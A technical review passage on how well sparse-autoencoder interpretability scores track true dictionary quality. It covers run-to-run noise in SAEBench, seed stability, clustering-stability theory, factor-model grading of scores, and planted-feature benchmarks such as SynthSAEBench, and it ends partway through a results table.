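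Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested several scores for image models by comparing trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. One score, which measures the similarity among images that activate the same latent, barely changed. Another, which measures how well an SAE preserves which images are close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

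Only two kinds of score passed consistently. Klotz and colleagues designed both, and both use labels. The first measures how well a few latents together predict a labelled attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. The second uses pairs of images that differ in only one attribute and checks whether the matching latents switch on or off as they should. This second score fell almost to zero for the untrained SAE.

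Untrained SAEs with more latents also get better matches by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's matching score from the trained one's before comparing sizes. Like the gap statistic, this subtraction corrects for an advantage that larger solutions have even when there is nothing to find. It doesn't correct for faults that come from training. For example, an "animal" latent that misses every dog would still predict the label "animal" much better than an untrained latent.

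## Repeatability, stability and agreement between scores

A score can pass a random-baseline control and still be too noisy to distinguish two trained dictionaries. Researchers can test for this without ground truth by scoring the same SAE again. They can also retrain the SAE to see whether it learns the same latents, or compare the rankings that different scores produce. All three checks can give good results even when the dictionary or the score is wrong.

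### Scoring the same SAE again

Chanin ran each SAEBench evaluation five times on one SAE of about 65,000 latents, which Google published for Gemma 2 2B. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines, for example, which latents autointerp samples.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | As share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
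| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |

The last column applies to someone who scores two SAEs once each. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin uses the *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which puts the 95 percent threshold at

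$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

At TPP's default setting of 10 latents, the threshold is larger than the score, so a single run couldn't reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin states that it is about 1.6*s* for three runs and 1.0*s* for five, but the formula in the same appendix gives 2.3*s* and 1.5*s*. Anyone who uses the lower, stated figures will accept some differences that are only noise.

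The percentages understate the noise in scores that have a high baseline. A probe that guesses is right half the time, so one-latent sparse probing scores only 0.222 above guessing, and its standard deviation is 4 percent of that margin. By this measure, it is about as noisy as SCR.

These runs also reuse the same datasets, so the five-dataset version of sparse probing could be highly repeatable and still rank SAEs differently on five other datasets. The 113 datasets in sae-probes reduce this risk somewhat.

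### Following SAEs through training

Chanin then trained four deliberately different SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka each with 50 and 100 active latents, and scored them at checkpoints over 1.5 billion tokens. Scores for reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL disentanglement all improved during training.

TPP rose for all four SAEs when it switched off 2, 5 or 10 latents, and fell for all four when it switched off 50 or more. This may be because training concentrates each profession in fewer latents. Switching off ten would then remove more of the target profession, while switching off 500 would also remove latents that the representations of other professions depend on. If so, the decline is evidence against switching off as many as 500 latents, not against the idea behind TPP.

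SCR is harder to defend in this way, because on both BatchTopK SAEs it fell at every setting, even with only two latents switched off. Growing feature absorption could cause this, since a concept spread over several specialised latents is harder to remove. Chanin didn't measure absorption on these SAEs, so this explanation remains possible.

To measure how well each score separates SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for autointerp. When the ratio is below 2, which SAE scores best at a single checkpoint depends largely on chance.

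Researchers more often compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, using three seeds for each. For 34 scores, many of them the same benchmark at different settings, Chanin calculated the share of variance that came from the variant rather than the seed or checkpoint. In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 20 percent in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

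Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20 percent: sae-probes with one and with five latents, RAVEL disentanglement, three closely related measures of reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever fire. On nine scores, each of the three seeds gave a different winner, which is fewer than the 13 or so expected by chance. If each seed's winner were picked at random from the four variants, all three would differ three times in eight.

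Chanin concludes that SAEBench can't yet distinguish between SAEs well enough to guide most design decisions. That is probably right, but the four variants may also be almost equally good, in which case even an accurate score wouldn't separate them. We would need to know the variants' true quality to tell which explanation is correct.

A score can also rank the variants consistently for the wrong reason. With 500 latents switched off, TPP ranked the same variant first for all three seeds, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 between seeds. At this same setting, TPP falls as SAEs train.

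### Training the same SAE again

Repeating the training tests the dictionary, not the score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents in each pair one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

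SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents between runs, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added.

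Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with an autointerp score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to fire on fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run represents clearly. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat its latents as a complete list of the model's features.

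Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They want researchers to report consistency between runs alongside sparsity and reconstruction. They measure consistency by the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions, which is the MCC with a second learned dictionary in place of the true one. They obtained 0.80 for TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M.

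The two papers conflict less than they seem to. An average of 0.80 could come from a dictionary in which three quarters of the latents have perfect copies and the rest have a cosine of 0.2 with their partners. Song and colleagues also used narrower SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more repeatable, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The papers do disagree about which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, whereas Song and colleagues found the highest consistency in TopK and BatchTopK on Pythia-160M. Neither result supports a general claim about the designs.

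Song and colleagues give practical reasons to care about consistency. If latents change from run to run, researchers can't replicate each other's findings about them and must label every new dictionary from scratch. They accept that a single run is fine for exploration, but argue that claims about safety need more than one. This seems right, because an auditor who finds no latent for deception in one dictionary has learned little if the next run might produce one.

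Some latents are more stable than others. In the Pythia-160M SAEs, the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most frequent had 0.96. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable latents also account for most of the reconstruction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms and matter little individually.

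Instability doesn't always mean that a run has failed. Gerasimov and colleagues show that the unstable latents often span the same low-dimensional space in every run and only divide it differently. Suppose one run has latents at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, and another has them at 45 and 135 degrees. Each latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with its match in the other run, although both pairs span the same plane.

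Spare latents can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 planted features. The SAEs matched the planted features closely, with an MCC of 0.95, but their MCC with one another was only 0.77 because the spare latents differed between runs.

### Why a stable answer can be wrong

Statisticians had the same hopes for stability in clustering. Because nobody can estimate how far a partition is from an unknown true one, *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* (von Luxburg and Ben-David, 2005) suggests checking whether an algorithm gives similar partitions on new samples of the data. If the data contain three clusters and the algorithm looks for four, it has to split one of them, and it may split a different one in each sample. On this reasoning, the most stable number of clusters should be the right one. The paper also warns that an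 algorithm that always returns the same trivial partition is perfectly stable.

A year later, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, showed that the reasoning also fails for non-trivial algorithms. They drew two samples from the same source, clustered each, and defined instability as the expected share of pairs of points on which the two partitions disagree. They then examined instability as the sample size goes to infinity.

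Their main theorem covers algorithms that minimise an objective, such as the *k*-means loss, and get arbitrarily close to the minimum with enough data. If only one partition achieves the minimum, the algorithm is stable, because both samples lead to partitions close to that one and therefore close to each other. This holds whether or not the best partition is meaningful.

For example, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters. But for any *k*, the *k*-means loss has exactly one best partition, which cuts the line into *k* equal pieces, so stability is perfect.

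In another of their examples, half the points lie evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16, forming two obvious clusters. With *k* = 3, *k*-means must split one of them, and both choices are equally good, so the result is unstable, as the original reasoning predicts. If 1 percent of the points are moved from the left group to the right, splitting the right group becomes slightly better, so with enough data *k*-means always splits it. The three-cluster result is then stable, although the data still contain two clusters.

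Ben-David and colleagues conclude that instability usually comes from symmetry, which real data rarely have. They proved that certain symmetries cause instability, and conjectured that any tie for the best partition does too. *Stability of k-Means Clustering* (Ben-David, Pál and Simon, 2007) settled the question for *k*-means by showing that stability depends entirely on the number of optimal solutions. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, stability measured on a finite sample is not guaranteed to be close to the true value.

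The clustering theorems assume that the algorithm finds the best solution, whereas Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to the many local optima in which training can end. Low overlap between seeds may therefore indicate a failure of optimisation, which the theorems don't cover. But their main lesson still applies to SAEs, because a training method that always found the best solution would be stable whenever that solution was unique, even if it didn't contain the network's features.

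The earlier example of animals and dogs shows how this could happen. The rival dictionary, whose "dog" latent points along $e_1 + e_2$, has a lower penalty on total strength than any other pair of latents that reconstructs that data perfectly. A perfect optimiser required to reconstruct the data exactly would therefore return the rival on every run, for a consistency of 1. The rival's MCC with the true features would be only 0.85, the average of 1 and 0.71. Song and colleagues describe consistency as a practical lower bound on recovery of the true features, which held in their experiments but fails here. Better optimisation could make absorption more repeatable.

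Agreement can also come from the same random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in one of its published collections. They suspect this is why another group found well-matched latents in SAEs from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Stability is more informative about individual latents. If a latent appears in nine runs with different seeds, it isn't an accident of one initialisation, and researchers can reuse its label. However, a stable latent may still represent an awkward concept, such as "animal except dog".

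### Do the scores agree?

Chanin compared how different scores ranked the same SAEs, since agreement between several scores may seem like better evidence than any one score. The comparison left out scores whose jitter was larger than the differences between SAEs. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08, which is almost no agreement, for the four Matryoshka variants.

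The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the scores measure different things. Suppose two scores both measure quality, with independent errors of the same size. Their correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\text{variance in quality}}{\text{variance in quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

A correlation of 0.44 among SAEs that differ a lot in quality would fall to 0.08 if their quality varied a third as much and the errors stayed the same. This calculation treats rank correlations like ordinary ones, but it shows that the same scores could plausibly produce both figures.

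Individual disagreements between scores are weak evidence because each panel had only four SAEs. Chanin highlights a correlation of −0.4 on the Matryoshka variants between sparse probing with one latent and with ten. Two unrelated rankings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5 percent of the time. The average of 0.44 is also hard to interpret because many of the pairs are the same benchmark at different settings, which are likely to agree more than scores of different kinds.

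### Grading scores without the truth

Under one strong assumption, agreement does reveal how accurate each score is. Suppose that every score is a mixture of true quality *q* and error:

$$s_i = a_i\,q + e_i$$

After rescaling *q* and each score to have a variance of 1, $a_i$ is the score's correlation with true quality, which I will call its accuracy. If the errors are independent of quality and of one another, two scores can correlate only because both track quality, so

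$$r_{12} = a_1 a_2, \qquad r_{13} = a_1 a_3, \qquad r_{23} = a_2 a_3$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}$$

and the other accuracies follow in the same way. Nobody has to observe *q*. This is a one-factor model, a standard tool in psychology for traits that researchers can't measure directly. It can't determine whether the accuracies are all positive or all negative, so someone has to assume that the scores generally point the right way.

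Three correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 imply accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Now suppose that the true accuracies stay the same, but the first two scores share a bias that raises their correlation to 0.70:

| | $r_{12}$ | $r_{13}$ | $r_{23}$ | Estimated $a_1$ | Estimated $a_2$ | Estimated $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Shared bias | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

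The shared bias makes the first two scores look more accurate than they are and the third look less accurate. We can't detect this from three scores alone, because the model has three unknown accuracies to fit to three correlations, so it fits both rows perfectly.

A fourth score makes it possible to check whether the errors are independent. If its accuracy is 0.5, its correlations with the other three are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. With independent errors, $r_{12}r_{34}$, $r_{13}r_{24}$ and $r_{14}r_{23}$ must all be equal, and here each is 0.168. The shared bias raises the first product to 0.21 and leaves the other two unchanged. But the products can still match if all four scores reward the same wrong thing, either to the same degree as they track quality or instead of tracking it. The calculation then measures how well each score tracks whatever the four have in common.

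In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) prove a version of this result for classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. They use balanced accuracy π, the average of a classifier's accuracy on true yeses and on true noes. If errors are independent and yeses and noes are equally common, the covariance between two classifiers is

$$(2\pi_1 - 1)(2\pi_2 - 1)$$

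Balanced accuracies of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 therefore give covariances of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the same as before. In simulations with 100 classifiers and 600 questions, the method identified the best classifier at least 80 percent of the time.

Parisi and colleagues also consider a "cartel", a group of classifiers that aim at a different target from the truth. A cartel adds a detectable second pattern to the covariances. If its target is unrelated to the truth and it has few enough members, researchers can still use the main pattern to grade the other classifiers correctly. The method fails if the cartel is too large. The independence assumption also failed without a cartel on some of their real datasets, where many of the 33 algorithms made identical errors.

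Nutrition researchers have long used the same calculation, which they call the method of triads. They compare a questionnaire about a person's usual diet, interviews about what the person ate in the past 24 hours, and a blood marker. *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire* reports three correlations for the vitamin folate, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.49, which give the questionnaire an accuracy of 0.68.

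But people who misremember their diet on a questionnaire may also misremember it in an interview. *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* warns that such shared errors can make the questionnaire look too accurate, and recommends blood markers, whose errors probably have other causes. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method sometimes produces impossible accuracies above 1, most often because the errors aren't independent. Some researchers therefore treat the method's estimate as an upper limit and the questionnaire's plain correlation with the blood marker as a lower limit. For folate, these limits are 0.68 and 0.45.

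### Are the errors of SAE scores independent?

Several SAE scores share a source of error. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent still fired on the same inputs but had another latent's decoder direction. This ruined the dictionary, and RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.70 to 0.29, while TPP and SCR fell to about zero. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp stayed the same to within noise, because all three use only the encoder. Agreement among these three scores is therefore no evidence about the quality of the decoder.

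Sparse probing, SCR and TPP also share data, since all three use a collection of biographies labelled by profession. An SAE that happens to represent professions well could score well on all of them. Changing L0 can also move many scores at once, so scores may correlate across SAEs with different L0 values for reasons that have little to do with quality.

Errors can also make scores disagree. At a fixed L0, absorption tends to improve reconstruction but makes it harder to detect a general concept from one latent. If, as a result, explained variance correlates negatively with sae-probes while both correlate positively with RAVEL, the formula requires the square root of a negative number.

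A more promising attempt would combine sae-probes, RAVEL and at least two other scores with different sources of error, and compare SAEs of the same width and L0. It would need far more than four SAEs. With 200 independent SAEs, a correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.05, but 200 variations on a few designs would provide less information. Even then, sae-probes and RAVEL both start from concepts that people have labelled, and neither depends much on the thousands of latents that match none of those concepts.

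## Synthetic benchmarks with planted features

Agreement between scores can't reveal the true quality of a dictionary trained on a language model. Researchers can measure true quality if they make the activations themselves from features they have chosen, much as statisticians plant clusters to test validity indices. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose *N* feature directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$ in a space with fewer than *N* dimensions.
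2. For each artificial input, choose which features fire and give each one a strength $c_i$. The rest get a strength of zero.
3. Add up the directions in those amounts, $a = \sum_i c_i d_i$, to get the activation.
4. Train an SAE on the activations alone.
5. Compare its latents with the planted features.

Elhage and colleagues used an early, related method in their 2022 toy models. They planted features in a small network's input, and training determined the directions in which the network stored them. Soon afterwards, researchers at the company Conjecture planted features in artificial activations and tried to recover them. Contrary to some initial expectations, a single-layer autoencoder with a penalty on the total strength of its hidden activations was enough.

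### Grading directions and grading firing

A latent's direction and its firing rule each need their own grade. The usual grade for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs latents with planted features one-to-one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the absolute cosines. With *L* latents whose directions are $w_j$,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |w_j^\top d_i|$$

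The F1 score grades firing. Precision *P* is the share of a latent's firings on which its feature is really present, and recall *R* is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Plain accuracy would be nearly useless here. If a feature is present on 0.5 percent of inputs, a latent that never fires has 99.5 percent accuracy but zero recall.

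The two grades can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. In the animal example, half of all inputs contain an animal and 20 percent contain a dog. Compare the absorbing dictionary from before with one that has perfect directions but a badly set threshold, so that its "dog" latent fires on every animal:

| Dictionary | "Animal" latent fires on | "Dog" latent fires on | MCC | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
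| Absorbing | animals except dogs | dogs | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Bad threshold | all animals | all animals | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The absorbing "animal" latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, for an F1 of 0.75, and its "dog" latent fires exactly when it should. The badly set "dog" latent has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57.

F1 also depends on which feature a latent is supposed to represent. The absorbing "dog" latent points exactly halfway between "animal" and "dog". If it tilted slightly towards "animal" and we graded it against its nearest feature, its F1 would drop from 1 to 0.57, and the absorbing dictionary would come second on both grades.

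Improving the feature directions doesn't automatically improve the feature activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes a sparse-coding alternative, reports that activation strengths become more accurate when the dictionary stays fixed and an optimiser computes them anew for each input.

### SynthSAEBench

Most data sets with planted features have been small, and each paper has built its own. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large standard data set, which Chanin later used to evaluate feature-quality scores.

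**Directions.** An optimiser starts with 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and pushes them slightly apart. The average direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but the number has only a small effect on this overlap, because the largest cosine among random directions grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N / D}$, where *N* is the number of directions and *D* the number of dimensions. (The paper omits the 2, which gives 0.11 here instead of 0.16.) A hundred times as many features would raise the largest cosine only to about 0.19.

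The features' firing rates follow a power law, from 40 percent for the most common to 0.05 percent for the rarest. The generator draws a number from a normal distribution for each feature, and correlates these numbers so that some features tend to fire together. A feature fires when its number exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate.

**Hierarchy.** Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of a parent's children can fire at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child also fires more strongly when its parent fires more strongly.

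Common features have an average strength of about 5 and rare ones about 4. On average, 34 features are active at once, and the activation vectors are about as long as those in a late layer of Pythia-160M.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Training one on 200 million activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could run five seeds for each setting. They tested five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45.

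Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance, the same pattern as on SAEBench. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on every measure. As L0 rose, recall improved and precision fell.

The planted data may have favoured Matryoshka. Its nested dictionaries had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes exactly match the numbers of roots, children and grandchildren in the planted trees. Nobody could arrange such a match for a language model. The match can't fully explain Matryoshka's lead, because it also led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso switched to deeper trees with two children per feature, though these still had 128 roots. But an experimenter who plants hierarchies will tend to favour a design made for hierarchies, which is the same general concern that Gaussian test data raises in clustering.

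The best F1 of any SAE was about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the planted labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes are linear, so the information is available to a linear encoder. However, the comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1, whereas an SAE latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero. Tuning a threshold for each latent might close some of the gap.

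MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions on the benchmark. When the planted features varied more in strength from one firing to the next, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design. Very strong firings make a direction easier to learn, but very weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

### Matching pursuit

The best reconstructions came from a design with some of the worst latents. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and picks latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction *w* has the largest overlap with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder *r*:

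$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (w^\top r)\,w$$

It stops after *k* rounds. In principle, this method should help with overlapping features, because a strong feature no longer makes its neighbours look active once it has been removed.

To test how overlap affects this design, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every other design but rose for matching pursuit, while MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits the overlap to improve its reconstruction.

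This could happen, for example, if the features are *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is 10*u* + 5*v* = (13, 4). The overlap is 13 with *u* and 11 with *v*, so the first round picks *u* with a strength of 13 and leaves (0, 4). The second round picks *v* with a strength of 3.2 and leaves (−1.92, 1.44). Both strengths are wrong, and neither feature can reduce the remainder further, but a third latent along (−0.8, 0.6) would remove it.

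The remainder points in that same direction whenever *u* is picked first, so training favors learning this third latent, even though it corresponds to no feature. If *u* and *v* were at right angles, two rounds would give the exact strengths and leave nothing more to learn.

A simple encoder can't fit remainders in this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this may be why ordinary SAEs are so hard to outperform in practice, even though more elaborate encoders look better in theory.

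### A simpler test with starker results

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on planted features with no tree structure or correlations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and had each feature fire independently with probability 0.00625, so 20 were active on average. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both matching the true values. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

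BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained about 67 percent of the variance and recovered three features out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 percent.

BatchTopK only loosens TopK's limit, so it could come very close to the dictionary TopK found. Its failure probably has more to do with where training got stuck than with what the design can represent.

Detecting which features are active is hard even in what the paper calls the simplest toy setting. Suppose an SAE has the correct directions and its encoder picks the 20 latents with the largest overlap with the input. An active feature contributes about 1 to its own latent's overlap. Interference from the other active features adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.48, which can push latents for some of the 3,180 inactive features into the top 20. By a rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 chosen latents belong to active features.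 An SAE could therefore have an MCC near 1 and an F1 near a third. In SynthSAEBench, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 and the features have strengths of 4 to 5, so firing is much easier to detect.

The same calculation gives the correct dictionary an explained variance of roughly 0.7. The SAEs that found three features reached 0.67, so on these data the correct dictionary could score only a few points higher on reconstruction. The classical uniqueness theorems don't apply here, because they require exact or nearly exact reconstruction.

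In a second version, firing probabilities varied from about three in a million to 6 percent, still with 20 features active on average. All four designs tested, including Matryoshka, explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent. This is the clearest evidence against ranking designs by explained variance, because their width and L0 were also about equal.

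The SAEs recovered a low percentage of the features, but these were almost exclusively the most common ones, which account for most of the firing. If each SAE's recovered features were exactly the most common ones, BatchTopK's 297 features would produce about 60 percent of all firings, and TopK's 43 percent of features would produce about 99 percent. That is acceptable for reconstructing typical inputs, but not for an auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

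### When the dictionary is narrower than the truth

In theoretical work, recovery usually means finding every feature. Cui and colleagues, for instance, say that an SAE fully recovers the features if its latents equal the features' true strengths, apart from their order and some spare latents that stay at zero. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't fully recover 16,384 features in this sense.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the smaller width because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. That may well be true of large models, but nobody has counted their features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the width a researcher chooses from the unknown number of features.

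Once a dictionary has to leave something out, there are several reasonable ideas of success, and they conflict. Imagine two SAEs with 4,096 latents each. In the first, every latent matches a different planted feature exactly, and the other 12,288 features have no latent. In the second, every latent is an equal mixture of four features, so that each feature has a cosine of 0.5 with one latent. MCC averages over 4,096 matched pairs. Korznikov and colleagues also use a different average, which takes each *planted feature's* similarity to its nearest latent:

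| | One feature per latent | Four features per latent |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average over planted features | 0.35 | 0.50 |

(In the first dictionary, a feature without a latent still has a cosine of about 0.13 with its nearest one by chance.) MCC rewards clean latents and ignores features that have no latent, while the other average rewards coverage even if every latent mixes several features. The first dictionary is clearly better for most uses of SAEs, where people label and adjust latents one at a time. But MCC alone would also give a perfect score to an SAE with ten latents that matched ten features, so it should be paired with a measure of coverage, preferably weighted by how often each feature fires or how much it matters.

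SynthSAEBench reports a related measure called uniqueness. It finds the planted feature nearest to each latent, counts the distinct features, and divides by the number of latents. A dictionary with many copies of the same latent gets a low score, but the ten-latent SAE would still get a perfect one.

The narrow width also affects what a poor result means. A narrow SAE lowers its squared error by hedging, so some of the mixing is the best answer to the problem it was given. This makes it hasty to conclude, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do, that the problem lies in SAE designs and training. They reason that the planted features really are linear directions, so the imperfect scores can't be blamed on the assumption that networks store features as directions. They acknowledge the incentive to hedge and treat it as part of the challenge, which is to find a method that learns clean features even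 when there isn't room for all of them.

That is a good goal for designers, but it doesn't tell us how much of the shortfall comes from having too few latents. Training the same designs with 16,384 latents on the same data could show this. Korznikov and colleagues used as many latents as there were true features, and three of their four designs still failed in both versions of the test, so a shortage of latents can't be the only problem.

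### Conflicting results on the same data

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, with this result at an L0 of 20:

| Design | Explained variance | Average over planted features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here reconstruction and recovery give the same order, and Matryoshka comes last on both. In the original paper it came first on recovery.

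The two experiments probably differ in more than the measure of recovery. If the last column averages over all 16,384 planted features, an SAE with 4,096 latents could hardly exceed 0.5, because at best it could share each latent among four features. The TopK SAE that scored 0.64 was therefore probably much wider. Korznikov and colleagues also kept the training settings from their simpler test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted theirs to the benchmark. For example, they gave Matryoshka a new auxiliary loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, which improved its results, especially at low L0. They didn't test plain TopK, which did best in the other experiment. Even when every feature is known, a ranking of SAE designs holds only for a particular width and training setup.

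Changing L0 can also reverse the relation between reconstruction and recovery. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Each feature was present 5 percent of the time, so a typical input had fewer than two.

| Active latents | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
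|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

The SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features, presumably because 13 active latents can rebuild an eight-dimensional activation in many ways unrelated to its one or two features. Errors at such different L0 values aren't comparable, but at matched L0, error was a better guide to feature recovery. TopK had lower error than an SAE with the standard penalty at every sparsity level tested. With about four latents active, TopK recovered all 22 features, while the SAE with the standard penalty recovered 77 percent.

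Raising L0 had the opposite effect on SynthSAEBench. When Korznikov and colleagues increased it from 20 to 100, well past the true value of 34, both explained variance and recovery improved for all four designs.

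## Testing the scores against planted features

When researchers plant the features themselves, they know the true quality of every SAE, so they can check how well the scores match it. Statisticians had long tested cluster validity indices this way, and Chanin did the same for sparse probing, TPP and SCR, using the 16,384 planted features of SynthSAEBench.

### Building the test

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs (the standard ReLU SAE, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit) at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Three deliberately bad dictionaries served as controls. One had random weights, another had random weights with thresholds tuned to give a normal L0, and the last had shuffled decoder directions. Chanin also included an oracle whose directions are the 4,096 most common planted features. Its latents fire exactly when those features do,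 with the right strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1.

All three scores normally use labelled text, so the test needed artificial versions:

- For sparse probing, there were 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some ask whether one planted feature is active, and others ask about a combination of two or three. The combinations imitate concepts, like "the letter L", that a network may not store as a single feature.
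- For TPP, 60 groups of four sibling features stood in for professions.
- For SCR, there were 9 to 12 pairs of concepts from different trees, one of them the target and the other the spurious attribute.

Some sparse probing and TPP tasks used only features outside the 4,096 most common. Chanin assumes that SAEs of this width don't learn these rarer features, so the tasks are negative controls whose scores shouldn't correlate with dictionary quality. SCR has no such control because the rarer features almost never occur together.

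### How the scores did

These are the rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs, for tasks on features inside the dictionary. The second column gives the number of latents that the probe uses, or that TPP and SCR switch off.

| Score | Latents | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
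| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
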